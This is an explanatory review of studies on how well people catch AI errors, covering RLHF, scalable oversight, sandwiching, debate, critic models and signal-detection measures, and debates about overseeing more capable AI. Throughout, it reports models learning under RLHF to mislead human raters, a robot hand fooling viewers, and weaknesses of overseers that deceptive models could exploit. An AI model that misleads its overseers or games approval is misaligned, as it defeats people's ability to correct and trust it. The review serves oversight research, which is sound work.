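# What studies of people catching AI errors imply for overseeing more capable AI

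## How researchers measure whether people catch an AI's errors

In human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), people judge an AI system's outputs, either to train the system or to decide whether to use its work. This is useful only if these overseers can tell wrong outputs from right ones. To measure this ability, researchers collect outputs they already know to be right or wrong, show them to people who do not have the answers, and count the mistakes those people catch. Most such experiments test people on the outputs of language models, which produce text and computer code in response to written requests. Developers already train language models on human judgements, and several plans for controlling more capable systems also rely on such judgements.

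### Why training depends on human judgement

The main training method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divide it into three steps in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, people rate a model's outputs, often by picking the better of two answers. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because asking a person about every output would cost too much. Finally, they train the original model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The method takes advantage of the fact that people can often recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one.

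The reward model is fitted to human approval, so training has no separate measure of whether an answer is true. Training therefore makes wrong answers more likely when overseers accept them and correct answers less likely when overseers reject them. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that was trained to grasp an object while overseers watched two-dimensional images. The hand ended up between the viewer and the object because, from that angle, the overseers could not tell it from a hand reaching for the object.

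Casper and colleagues regard some weaknesses of human feedback as tractable, such as mistakes from haste or inattention. They classify two others as fundamental, meaning that a real fix would require a method other than RLHF: people cannot judge performance well on difficult tasks, and people can be misled.

Research on scalable oversight tries to deal with this. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. One proposed method uses a critic, an AI that points out flaws in another AI's output. Another is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. These methods change what the overseer looks at, but someone still has to recognise which criticism is valid or which argument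 is sound. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, state the underlying assumption that judging the help must be easier than judging the original work, just as confirming a bug in a program is easier than finding it. Experiments can test whether that holds for a given task.

### The standard experiment

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) follows the usual design. It tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder to spot, using two tasks for which the right answer, or ground truth, could be verified. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had already determined the right answer. In the second, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed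 every automatic test for the problem (34 on average).

The overseers then judged outputs on 250 questions per task. They had three minutes for each question about a passage and ten minutes for each program, and in the programming task they could write tests and run the code. Each overseer gave a confidence of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% that the output was correct. Wen and colleagues counted only answers above 50% as acceptance, so a completely unsure overseer counted as rejecting the output. This threshold raises both the number of errors caught and the number of correct answers rejected, although the payment scheme discouraged people from choosing 50%.

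How a study records people's judgments can change its result considerably. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, experts said how much they agreed with the AI's outputs, some of which contained planted errors. By that measure, they caught 44% of the errors. But they later revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right, so the revisions alone would have shown almost no sign that they had noticed the errors.

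The time limit imitates the working conditions of paid raters, who are often paid per item and so have a reason to hurry. It also makes the overseer weaker than the people who wrote the answer key. Bowman and colleagues gave participants five minutes to answer questions about stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, so that they would need the AI's help. This is a convenient way to create a gap in ability, but another twenty minutes would close it, whereas extra time may not close a gap in knowledge or skill.

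Researchers also need a baseline for the catch rate. Wen and colleagues compared outputs of the same model before and after RLHF, without telling overseers which version they were judging. No overseer saw a question twice. Other studies compare overseers with and without AI help. Bowman and colleagues compared people working with a model to the people alone and to the model alone.

The score that a method of oversight must beat depends on how often the AI is right, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) show in *Confirmation bias*. Many experiments use consultancy as the baseline, in which one AI argues for a single answer before a human judge, and the researchers assign it the right answer half the time. A judge who always believes the AI scores 50%, which any useful method should beat. Equal numbers of right and wrong answers also let researchers measure equally well how often judges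 accept wrong answers and how often they reject right ones. Real overseers, however, usually know that the system is right more often than not. Recchia and colleagues therefore told participants that the model was correct most of the time but not always, and used questions on which the model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, was right 75% of the time. A person who accepted every answer would score 75%, so one who checked diligently and scored 70% would have done worse than by not checking at all.

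### Where the errors come from and who looks for them

Researchers can study errors that a model made on its own or insert errors deliberately. Natural errors are the ones that matter in practice, but someone has to find them before they can be used in a study. If an earlier overseer found them, the collection leaves out everything that overseer missed. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used both kinds in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* and found a trade-off, as they expected. Bugs inserted by paid programmers were more severe and harder to spot than bugs raters had already caught, but they were unlike the mistakes models typically make. Wen and colleagues used automatic tests to identify natural failures, so no overseer had to notice them first.

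An advantage of planting errors is that the researcher knows exactly what is wrong and can vary it. In *EduPanel*, the experts caught 29% of planted errors that shifted a rating by two points, 41% of those that shifted it by three and 55% of those that shifted it by four. A study's catch rate can therefore depend heavily on how large its planted errors are, which is a reason to distrust comparisons of raw catch rates between studies.

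The studies also use different kinds of people as overseers. Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and chose questions that would be hard for people without specialised knowledge. Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers for the passages, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and ten engineering and computer science students for the programs. McAleese and colleagues used reviewers from the pool of people who helped OpenAI train ChatGPT. These reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with the programming language Python and spent around fifty minutes on each piece of code.

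Some studies also combine several people's answers. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters and mostly reported the answer that won a vote among three of them. Voting removes individual slips but does little about mistakes that people share. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, different overseers' verdicts correlated with one another at 0.63 but with the programs' actual correctness at only 0.49, so overseers who agree may be making the same error.

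### Sandwiching

In most of these designs, the researchers know the answer and the overseers do not. Sandwiching uses this arrangement to test scalable oversight. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, proposed it in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues developed it into a research programme. The researchers choose a task on which a model's ability lies between that of ordinary people and that of experts. The non-experts must then get the model to perform the task reliably, using any technique they like except help from the experts, including anything the experts have written. The experts take part only at the end, when they check how well the non-experts did.

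Medical advice is the standard example. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any clinician has read, but also on a lot of outdated and mistaken material. The experiment would test whether people with no medical training, without consulting a doctor or a textbook, can get the model to give only sound advice. They might ask the same question in many ways and keep only the answers that stay the same and come with plausible evidence. Clinicians would then grade the result.

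The non-experts are meant to stand in for humanity dealing with a future system that knows more than anyone. They have a capable but untrustworthy assistant and no direct way to find out whether they have been fooled, though in the experiment, experts can tell them afterwards. The full proposal has two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work until they are satisfied with the model. In the outer loop, experts review the result and researchers revise the technique. The aim is a technique reliable enough that people could get a correct result by running the inner loop once, without the outer loop.

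In their first experiment, Bowman and colleagues simplified the scheme by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using an existing answer key instead of experts. Most later experiments make similar simplifications, so "sandwiching" in practice often involves little more than a weak overseer, a stronger model and a reliable answer key.

### Detection, false alarms and escaped errors

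Four numbers describe the outcome of such an experiment. Model accuracy, *a*, is the share of outputs that are correct. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer judges to be wrong. The false alarm rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that the overseer judges to be wrong. An escaped error is a wrong output that the overseer accepts, and escaped errors make up this share of all outputs:

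escaped errors = (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)

Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, of which 70 are correct and 30 are wrong. The overseer rejects 18 of the wrong ones and 14 of the correct ones, so *d* is 18/30, or 60%, and *f* is 14/70, or 20%. Twelve errors escape, which matches the formula (0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12). Of the 68 outputs the overseer accepts, about 18% are wrong, compared with 30% without checking, but 14 correct outputs are lost.

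Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is (1 − *a*)*d* + *a*(1 − *f*). Here it is 74%, because the overseer caught 18 errors and accepted 56 correct outputs. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many errors get through, as two other overseers of the same 100 outputs illustrate.

| Overseer | Wrong outputs rejected (of 30) | Correct outputs rejected (of 70) | *d* | *f* | Overall accuracy | Escaped errors |
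|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 18 | 14 | 60% | 20% | 74% | 12 |
| Rarely objects | 6 | 2 | 20% | 3% | 74% | 24 |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 70% | 30 |

The second overseer lets through twice as many errors as the first but has the same overall accuracy. The third checks nothing and scores only four points lower. Most outputs are correct, so overall accuracy depends mainly on how the overseer treats correct outputs.

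The same thing happens with real data. With one form of AI assistance that Shi and colleagues tested, raters' overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but their accuracy on questions the model got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The raters answered each question themselves instead of judging the model's answer, so the second pair of figures measures how often they could have corrected the model. This is not quite a detection rate, because a rater can disagree with a wrong answer and still be wrong.

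Terminology varies between papers. Wen and colleagues use "false positive rate" to mean the share of wrong outputs that people accept, which is 1 − *d* in the notation used here, not *f*.

### Sensitivity and threshold

The first two overseers in the table differ in how readily they object. Researchers use signal detection theory to separate this from how well overseers can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to AI oversight. In this theory, each output gives the overseer an impression of how suspicious it is, and the overseer objects when that impression passes a threshold. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but some correct outputs look more suspicious than some wrong ones.

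If the impressions in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, the two quantities can be worked out from *d* and *f* alone. Measure suspicion in standard deviations, with the average correct output at zero and the average wrong output at a distance *d*′ (read "d prime") above it, and call the threshold *t*. Let *z*(*p*) be the point on a standard bell curve below which a share *p* of cases falls, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Then *z*(*f*) equals −*t* and *z*(*d*) equals *d*′ − *t*. Subtracting one from the other removes the threshold:

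*d*′ = *z*(*d*) − *z*(*f*)

This is the overseer's sensitivity. In the worked example it is 0.25 − (−0.84), or about 1.1, with the threshold at 0.84. The overseer who rarely objects has a sensitivity of about 1.06 and a threshold of 1.90. The two tell good work from bad almost equally well, but the second needs far more evidence before objecting. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of planted errors with a false alarm rate of 10%, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.13. They caught fewer errors than the overseer in the worked example mainly because they objected less readily.

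Researchers often report the threshold as the criterion *c* = −½[*z*(*d*) + *z*(*f*)], the distance between the threshold and the midpoint of the two curves. A positive value means that the overseer is reluctant to object. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models as overseers, points out that accuracy can change because an overseer gets better at telling errors from correct work or because it becomes more suspicious, and that the two call for opposite remedies. Training, tools or more time can improve the overseer's ability to tell errors from correct work. Changing the instructions or incentives can shift the threshold, but lowering it to catch more errors always produces more false alarms.

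Incentives can move the threshold the wrong way. Wen and colleagues paid $3 for a correct verdict on the question-answering task and $1.50 for an incorrect one, which rewards overall accuracy. With a model that is right 70% of the time, an overseer as sensitive as the one in the worked example can reach an overall accuracy of at most about 76%. At the threshold that achieves this, the overseer catches only 41% of the errors. Someone who responded perfectly to the payment would therefore let through about 18 errors in every 100 outputs, compared with 12 for the overseer in the example.

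People's threshold for making a judgment can shift while their accuracy stays the same, as an experiment by Benk and Miller (2026), *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found. They had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, and gave some of them advice that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but the criterion, or threshold, for declaring the theme present fell by 0.19 among people who received only a recommendation and by 0.34 among those who also received an explanation. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but no different criterion. Because participants were looking for themes in a puzzle rather than an AI's mistakes, the result does not establish whether AI advice raises or lowers people's threshold for objecting to the AI itself.

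### Known answers and superhuman work

All of these measurements need an answer key from a source more reliable than the overseer, and for work beyond human ability there may be no such source. Researchers can therefore observe people checking AI only on tasks that can already be checked another way.

To measure whether people catch an AI's errors, researchers need tasks with reliable reference answers on which the AI makes mistakes, and this limits which tasks they can use. Shi and colleagues reviewed more than forty sets of test questions and kept only those whose reference answers were at least 90% accurate and on which their screening model scored below 70%. They needed tasks on which both people and models made mistakes, and they often left a set out because models already answered nearly everything correctly. As models improve, the tasks that pass a filter like this are increasingly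 the ones on which AI is unusually weak.

An answer key that is accurate enough to grade a weak model can be too inaccurate to grade a strong one. On yes-or-no questions, suppose a key is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If the model is right 70% of the time, the key marks 34 of every 100 answers wrong, and seven of those are correct. If the model is right 95% of the time, the key marks 14 wrong, and nine or ten of those are correct. An overseer who rightly accepted the correct answers would be recorded as having missed most of the stronger model's errors.

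Sandwiching avoids part of the problem, because the overseers are less capable than the model they supervise. But some human still has the knowledge they lack. An expert can say what the error was, and a determined amateur could perhaps have looked it up. Assuming that people would succeed or fail in the same way against errors that no human can explain goes beyond what these studies test. Bowman and colleagues wrote that the systems available in 2022 differed in many important ways from the future systems that most concerned them. One difference they named is that a future model may be trying to mislead its overseers, which an ordinary answer key does not capture. To draw conclusions about such models, researchers have to measure detection at the levels of ability they can test and then decide how far the pattern extends.

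## Three views of what the studies predict

Researchers disagree about how far these results will extend to more capable AI. Pessimists expect people to miss a growing share of errors as models improve. Optimists expect people to keep up if other AI systems help them check. Sceptics think the experiments so far differ too much from overseeing more capable AI to support either forecast. Some researchers have contributed to more than one of these arguments. Samuel Bowman, for instance, led the sandwiching experiment that optimists cite and co-wrote the paper by Wen and colleagues that pessimists cite.

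### The case that detection will fail

Casper and colleagues give the fullest version of the pessimistic case in their survey of RLHF, and McAleese and colleagues give a short version at the start of their paper on AI critics. The argument has four premises.

1. Errors get harder to see as tasks get harder. Casper and colleagues argue that people can judge difficult work badly even with complete information and plenty of time. McAleese and colleagues expect that even seasoned experts will soon be unable to tell reliably whether a model's output is correct.
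2. Training rewards what looks right. Casper and colleagues point out that models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, which can earn them better ratings.
3. People defer to systems that are usually right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that even highly trained judges may assume a model is very competent, since otherwise nobody would be paying them to evaluate it.
4. Nobody knows how to correct for the resulting mistakes. Casper and colleagues think people will misjudge superhuman systems in systematic ways that are very hard to model.

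If all four premises hold, the detection rate falls as models improve, while developers who rely on ratings see only that approval is rising.

Training can lower the detection rate even if errors become no subtler and overseers no less careful, because it removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose a model makes 100 errors. Fifty are conspicuous, and overseers catch 90% of those. The other 50 are well hidden, and overseers catch 10%, so the overall detection rate is 50%. Training then removes 40 of the conspicuous errors and none of the hidden ones. Overseers now catch 14 of the remaining 60. The detection rate falls to 23%, although the number of missed errors also falls slightly, from 50 to 46.

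The detection rate can therefore fall without more errors getting through. But many more would get through if training also made hidden errors more common, which could happen if convincing wrong answers earn more approval than honest admissions of uncertainty. If the hidden errors in the example doubled to 100, 91 errors would get through.

Casper and colleagues object to relying on RLHF alone, which is a narrower claim than that human oversight will fail altogether. They recommend combining several safeguards so that one can compensate for another, and they call their distinction between tractable and fundamental problems a soft one. McAleese and colleagues use the pessimistic argument as a reason to build AI critics. Neither group argues that people will fail even with AI help.

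Others doubt that help will be enough. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI and now leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, has long proposed using AI to do alignment research. In a discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a critic of that plan argued that selecting research because it looks promising to human reviewers also selects for research that fools them. The critic applied Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it, and concluded that evaluation is no easier than generation under such optimisation. Leike replied that it was very unclear how big a problem this would be for alignment research. They disagree partly about how strongly training favours work that fools the reviewer, which studies of people checking a fixed set of answers do not measure.

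### The case that assisted oversight can keep pace

Optimists usually accept that unaided human judgement has a limit, and they base their case on what people can do with help. In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), Leike said that developers could for now pay people to decide which of two responses was better or whether a statement was true, but that this would eventually stop working.

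1. Judging is easier than producing. Leike (2022), in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, calls this a very general principle and applies it to alignment research as well.
2. An AI can turn a hard judgement into an easier one, as Saunders and colleagues assume when they give overseers a critic.
3. The helper improves along with the AI it checks. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models were generally better at criticising their own answers, even though those answers were harder to criticise. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, make a related claim about debate: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."
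4. People need to oversee only a limited kind of system directly. Leike's goal is an AI that can do alignment research well enough to help solve the problem for its successors.

Irving and colleagues explain how people could supervise an AI far more capable than themselves. For some tasks, people can demonstrate what they want. For harder ones, they can only judge the result, such as a robot's backflip. When they can't judge the result either, a second AI can point out a flaw in it. If they can't tell whether that flaw is real, the first AI can point out a flaw in the criticism, and so on until the argument reaches a statement they can judge.

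The judge never has to follow the whole argument but does have to assess its final statement correctly. If people are consistently wrong about that statement, a longer exchange does not help. Irving and colleagues therefore treat their claim about lying as an empirical one, which may be true in some settings and false in others.

Optimists also hope to benefit from differences between human and machine judgement. *Human-AI complementarity: a goal for amplified oversight*, an Alignment Forum post, argues that people and AI have complementary strengths and weaknesses. A method that combines them well could give a better training signal than human or AI raters alone. This works only if people still know or notice something the AI does not.

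Some of the optimists' own findings expose a gap in their argument. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could explain the flaw. They found no clear sign that explanation was catching up as models grew, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge they leave out of their critiques. Such models could write better critiques over time and still omit the most important errors.

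The evidence also comes from fairly easy work. In a post about the same research, Leike, Wu and Yeh acknowledged that summarisation is not difficult, since people need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. They still found the results encouraging, and wrote that in the long run they wanted trusted assistants to do all the cognitive labour of evaluation so that people could focus on communicating their preferences. Oversight would then depend mainly on whether people can trust the assistants, which experiments that count the errors people catch would test only indirectly.

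Bowman and colleagues called their result a sign that scalable oversight would be "tractable to study with present models," which is a weaker claim than saying that oversight will work. They described their method, in which people simply talked to the model, as a trivial baseline and said that it did not fully succeed.

### The case that present studies settle little

Recchia and colleagues give reasons to doubt the encouraging results, and *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) gives reasons to doubt one of the most worrying results. Together, these arguments supply five premises.

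1. Overseers often knew things the model did not. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' data and concluded that this probably contributed to the good results. The advantage shrinks as models learn more.
2. The tasks were short and had definite answers. Recchia and colleagues count their own use of two-option questions as a limitation. They also object to studies in which the models get stronger but the questions stay equally hard, because people will give future models harder problems.
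3. The models were not trying to mislead anyone. Some overseers found errors by questioning a model until it contradicted itself, which would probably fail against a competent deceiver or a model whose false beliefs were consistent.
4. The baselines were too easy to beat. Recchia and colleagues favour open consultancy, in which an AI argues for whichever answer it prefers, as a stricter comparison. In 2025 they knew of no public test in which an oversight method had beaten it with human judges and a modern frontier model.
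5. Some apparent failures may come from the way researchers trained the models. Chandna and colleagues argue that the experiment by Wen and colleagues made misleading behaviour unusually likely.

The fifth premise depends on how Wen and colleagues set up their question-answering task. According to Chandna and colleagues, the reward model scored arguments about a story without seeing the story, and the model being trained usually saw too little of it to work out the answer. The model could therefore learn to be persuasive but had little opportunity to learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one of the settings, and also switched to a newer model, training made the answers more accurate.

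This weakens the evidence for the pessimistic case but does not show that people catch errors well. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human overseers or rerun the programming experiment. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in production systems trained on feedback from users. They question how strong the incentive is when developers train on ratings from paid annotators. Micah Carroll co-wrote both this critique and the survey by Casper and colleagues, and the two positions are compatible.

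Sceptical objections weaken findings that people catch errors more than findings that people miss them. If people miss the errors of a weak model that isn't trying to fool them, they will probably do no better against a strong model that is. Success has more possible explanations, such as the overseers' own knowledge or the model's clumsiness. Wen and colleagues' negative result is an exception, because the training in their study may have been unrealistic.

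Taken too far, the sceptical case would mean we could learn nothing before superhuman models exist. Sandwiching offers a way round this. Bowman and colleagues argue that when people succeed just by talking to a model, their success is nearly as strong evidence as success in the full experiment, though only for that task and level of ability.

Recchia and colleagues also suggest more informative experiments. One would give overseers more time or computing power to see whether they do better on questions where their first belief was wrong. Another would test overseers who already know, or can guess, what the AI claims. For example, someone checking whether a model is telling the truth about being aligned knows beforehand what it will say, and that expectation may influence how they read the evidence.

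### How the positions have changed

Leike became more optimistic between 2022 and 2026, but mostly for reasons unrelated to whether people catch errors. Early in 2025, he was nervous enough about deception and cheating in new models to write an internal memo at Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, January 2026), he thought the memo had aged badly and said he was more optimistic than ever. His main evidence was automated auditing, in which one AI tries to provoke bad behaviour from the model being tested and another judges the result. Anthropic's models improved greatly on this measure between May and November 2025, though he called the measure very imperfect.

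He was more cautious about assisted oversight. His team had spent much of 2025 on scalable oversight for "hard fuzzy tasks," which have no crisp right answer, and had not made much progress. He didn't know why, but his best guess was that the tasks they had labels for did not benefit from extra reasoning. He also wrote that people are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what models produce. Once they can't, he expects that many current methods will no longer work the same way.

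His plan depends on automating alignment research before that happens. He argues that people will be able to follow the work of a human-level AI researcher because alignment research is their own field. A commenter on the essay objected that many copies of one model, or of closely related models, would make the same mistakes, whereas independent groups in human science catch one another's errors. The commenter also argued that every stage of research involves small judgements, such as what to plot and which patterns to pursue, so people could not check only the judgement-heavy parts and trust the rest.

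In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that some kinds of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others, and that automation is more promising for the easier kinds. If he is right, Leike's general principle may hold for some research but not for the parts people most need help with.

Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, is less optimistic than Leike, but they agree about current systems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned." Both think the unsolved problem lies ahead, so good behaviour in today's models does little to settle their disagreement.

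Developers have also had more chances to correct mistakes than some people expected. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), fewer people now believe that alignment must succeed on the first try, though Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, still fears there won't be enough time to iterate. But developers can learn only from failures that someone notices, so this reason for optimism also depends on detecting errors.

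### Where the views make different predictions

Experiments could test each of the following predictions.

1. As models get stronger, the same overseers catch a smaller share of their errors at the same false alarm rate. Pessimists predict this, and optimists can accept it for people without help. Sceptics would want the problems to get harder along with the models, and would want researchers to measure what the overseers already know.
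2. Given two equally accurate models, people catch fewer errors from the one that has had more training on human approval. Pessimists expect a clear difference. Chandna and colleagues' critique suggests that it will shrink when the model and the reward model both have enough information to tell right from wrong.
3. People catch a smaller share of the same errors when those errors are rarer. This follows from the pessimists' premise about deference. If it is false, people should check a system that is right 99% of the time as well as one that is right 75% of the time.
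4. Critics help people catch more errors without causing more false alarms, and the benefit lasts as both the critic and the AI it checks improve. Optimists need both parts to be true. Pessimists expect more and more flaws that the critic misses or cannot explain.
5. People who see an AI's suggested answer correct it often enough that they do better than the AI alone. Optimists who hope for complementarity expect this to last. Recchia and colleagues' argument implies that it will fade once models know nearly everything their overseers know.
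6. Judges who watch two AIs debate reach the truth more often than judges who hear one AI argue for the answer it prefers, and stronger debaters do not make them less accurate. Otherwise, Irving and colleagues' claim about lying would not support using debate to supervise stronger systems.
7. Experts can find the flaws in expert-level work with much less effort than it takes to produce it. Leike's principle predicts this for alignment research in general, whereas Carlsmith's argument predicts large differences between kinds of research.
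8. When overseers consistently miss one kind of error, training on their judgements makes that error more common. Pessimists expect this even if the overseers catch most other errors, while optimists expect developers to notice the problem and correct it in later models. Researchers could test this by training models on the judgements of overseers with a known blind spot, then counting every error with a complete answer key.

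## Do people catch fewer errors as models overtake them?

The direct way to answer this is to show the same people the outputs of several generations of models and count how many of each model's errors they catch. The best-known comparison across generations, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), does part of this. It tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 and, separately, how well people could judge such models' answers.

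### Fewer refusals, more wrong answers

The 32 models were ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience, an open research project. Some were raw models, which had learned only to continue text. Developers had trained the others further to follow instructions, often with human feedback. Nine of the raw LLaMA and BLOOM models had a counterpart that differed only in this extra training, so Zhou and colleagues could separate the effects of the training from the effects of size.

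Each model answered questions of five kinds: adding numbers of up to 100 digits, solving anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering science questions from school to graduate level, and extracting or reformatting information in a text. In a first survey, people said how hard they expected such questions to be, and the researchers used their replies to rate the difficulty of every question. The researchers phrased each question in 15 ways and collected about 4.2 million responses from the models. They sorted these into correct, incorrect and avoidant, which covers refusals, evasions and text that does not answer the question.

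Later models gave more correct answers. They also gave more incorrect ones, because they avoided far fewer questions. By GPT-4, avoidance had almost disappeared. In the matched pairs, the extra training lowered avoidance and raised the share of wrong answers. The models improved at hard questions but kept failing at some easy ones. GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, for example, came mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty.

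Most of the raw models' responses counted as avoidance were text that nobody could read as an answer, so their avoidance was less prudent than it sounds. When later models avoided a question, they more often said they did not know, which is more useful, but they did this too rarely to make up for the overall decline.

In a second survey, people marked each model output as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. Zhou and colleagues plotted how often people accepted wrong answers against the difficulty of the question. People accepted them rarely enough for safe use only on easy sums and a wider range of anagrams, both of which are quick to check. Elsewhere, they often accepted wrong answers even to easy questions. The models were wrong more often on hard questions, and people could tell which questions were hard, but people did not reject more of the answers to them.

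The survey results are broken down by difficulty, not by model, so they do not show whether people catch a smaller share of GPT-4's errors than of GPT-3's. But the two halves of the study together suggest how more errors could get through even if people kept catching the same share. Suppose an early model answers 20 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and gives no usable answer to 60. If people catch half of the wrong answers, they miss 10. Suppose a later model answers 60 correctly, gets 36 wrong and gives no usable answer to four. If people still catch half, they miss 18, even though the later model answers three times as many questions correctly.

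The same example shows how much a trend can depend on what counts as an error. The detection rate is 50% for both models if only wrong answers count, but it falls from 88% to 55% if non-answers, which everybody notices, count too.

Wout Schellaert, one of the researchers, drew a stronger conclusion in AlphaGalileo's press release about the work, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*. He said user supervision "is not the solution" because people rely on models too much and cannot recognise wrong results. The survey supports this for the people it tested, who were mostly not experts, but it provides little evidence about trained reviewers with tools and plenty of time.

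The models are also old, all from 2023 or earlier, and Zhou and colleagues left out models that use external tools or more sophisticated reasoning techniques, which they thought might behave differently. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of cases in which newer systems, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still failed at easy questions or attempted ones beyond their ability. They call these examples anecdotal, and they did not test whether people notice the mistakes.

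### How detection can fall while fewer errors escape

Even a study that showed the same people several generations of models could be misread, because a better model makes fewer errors and different ones. In the earlier example, an overseer caught 18 of the 30 errors in 100 outputs. Suppose 20 of those errors were easy to spot and the overseer caught 16 of them (80%), while the other ten were hard to spot and the overseer caught two (20%). The overall detection rate was 60%, and 12 errors escaped.

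The model's successor makes only two easy errors and eight hard ones. The overseer still catches 80% of easy errors and 20% of hard ones, or 3.2 of the ten on average. The detection rate has dropped to 32%, but the overseer misses only 6.8 errors.

This is a selection effect. The model improved most on the kind of mistake that people also find easiest to see, which removed most of the errors that people notice but few of those they miss. Pessimists about oversight point out that training on human approval can shift the mix in the same way, by rewarding a model for fooling people, but nothing rewarded this model for doing so.

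In symbols, let *s* be the share of errors that are easy to spot. The overall detection rate is then

*d* = *s* × *d*(easy) + (1 − *s*) × *d*(hard)

In the example, *s* falls from two thirds to one fifth while both detection rates stay the same. The table adds two cases that show other possible causes of a downward trend. The number of errors caught is in brackets.

| Per 100 outputs | Easy errors | Hard errors | *d* | Escaped errors |
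|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 20 (16) | 10 (2) | 60% | 12 |
| Successor, same checking | 2 (1.6) | 8 (1.6) | 32% | 6.8 |
| Successor, worse checking | 2 (1.2) | 8 (0.8) | 20% | 8 |
| Successor, harder work | 6 (4.8) | 24 (4.8) | 32% | 20.4 |

In the third row, people have become worse at checking and catch 60% of easy errors and 10% of hard ones. A researcher can measure how much of the fall from 60% to 20% this explains by applying the new rates to the earlier model's errors. At those rates, people would have caught 13 of the 30 errors, or 43%. Worse checking therefore accounts for 17 points of the fall, and the change in the mix of easy and hard errors accounts for the other 23. Epidemiologists use the same method when they adjust death rates for age to compare countries.

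Even in that row, fewer errors escape than before. The successor makes only ten errors, so an overseer who caught none of them would still let through fewer than the 12 that people missed from the earlier model. Whenever a new model makes fewer errors per output than people used to miss, fewer must escape, however badly people check.

The last row shows when this reassurance fails. People give the successor harder work until it is wrong as often as the earlier model was, with the same mix of errors as in the second row. They still catch 32% of errors, so 20.4 escape. A fall in escaped errors on a fixed set of questions is reassuring only if people keep asking those questions. For this reason, Recchia and colleagues object to experiments that use better models without harder questions.

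This is also better news for people who use a model's work than for people who train on judgements of it. Overseers who catch 32% of errors approve about two thirds of the model's remaining wrong outputs, so training on their verdicts would reward most of those mistakes.

### Whether real errors change in this way

The example assumes that the errors people can easily spot disappear first. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* offers some evidence for this in recent models. The models answered almost all of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly, and their remaining errors were concentrated in questions that required reasoning about conditional probabilities or depended on scientific knowledge that was still changing. Models from different families also gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions, so checking one model against another could have missed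 those errors. However, the study did not test whether people could spot the errors, and a question that is hard to answer may have a wrong answer that is easy to spot.

Zhou and colleagues' results suggest the opposite for older models, which improved at hard questions but kept failing at easy ones. If that pattern held, the mix of errors could become easier to spot as models improved. Researchers have to determine separately for each pair of models whether the selection effect operates and how strong it is.

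Whether people catch a mistake depends on the kind of mistake as well as the difficulty of the question. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) compared several kinds of flaw in written chains of reasoning and found that omissions were the hardest for both people and models to detect. Readers can see a contradiction or an invented fact in the text, but to notice a missing premise they have to realize that it should be there. If a model stopped contradicting itself but left out premises as often as before, people would catch a smaller share of its errors even if they were as good at spotting each kind as before.

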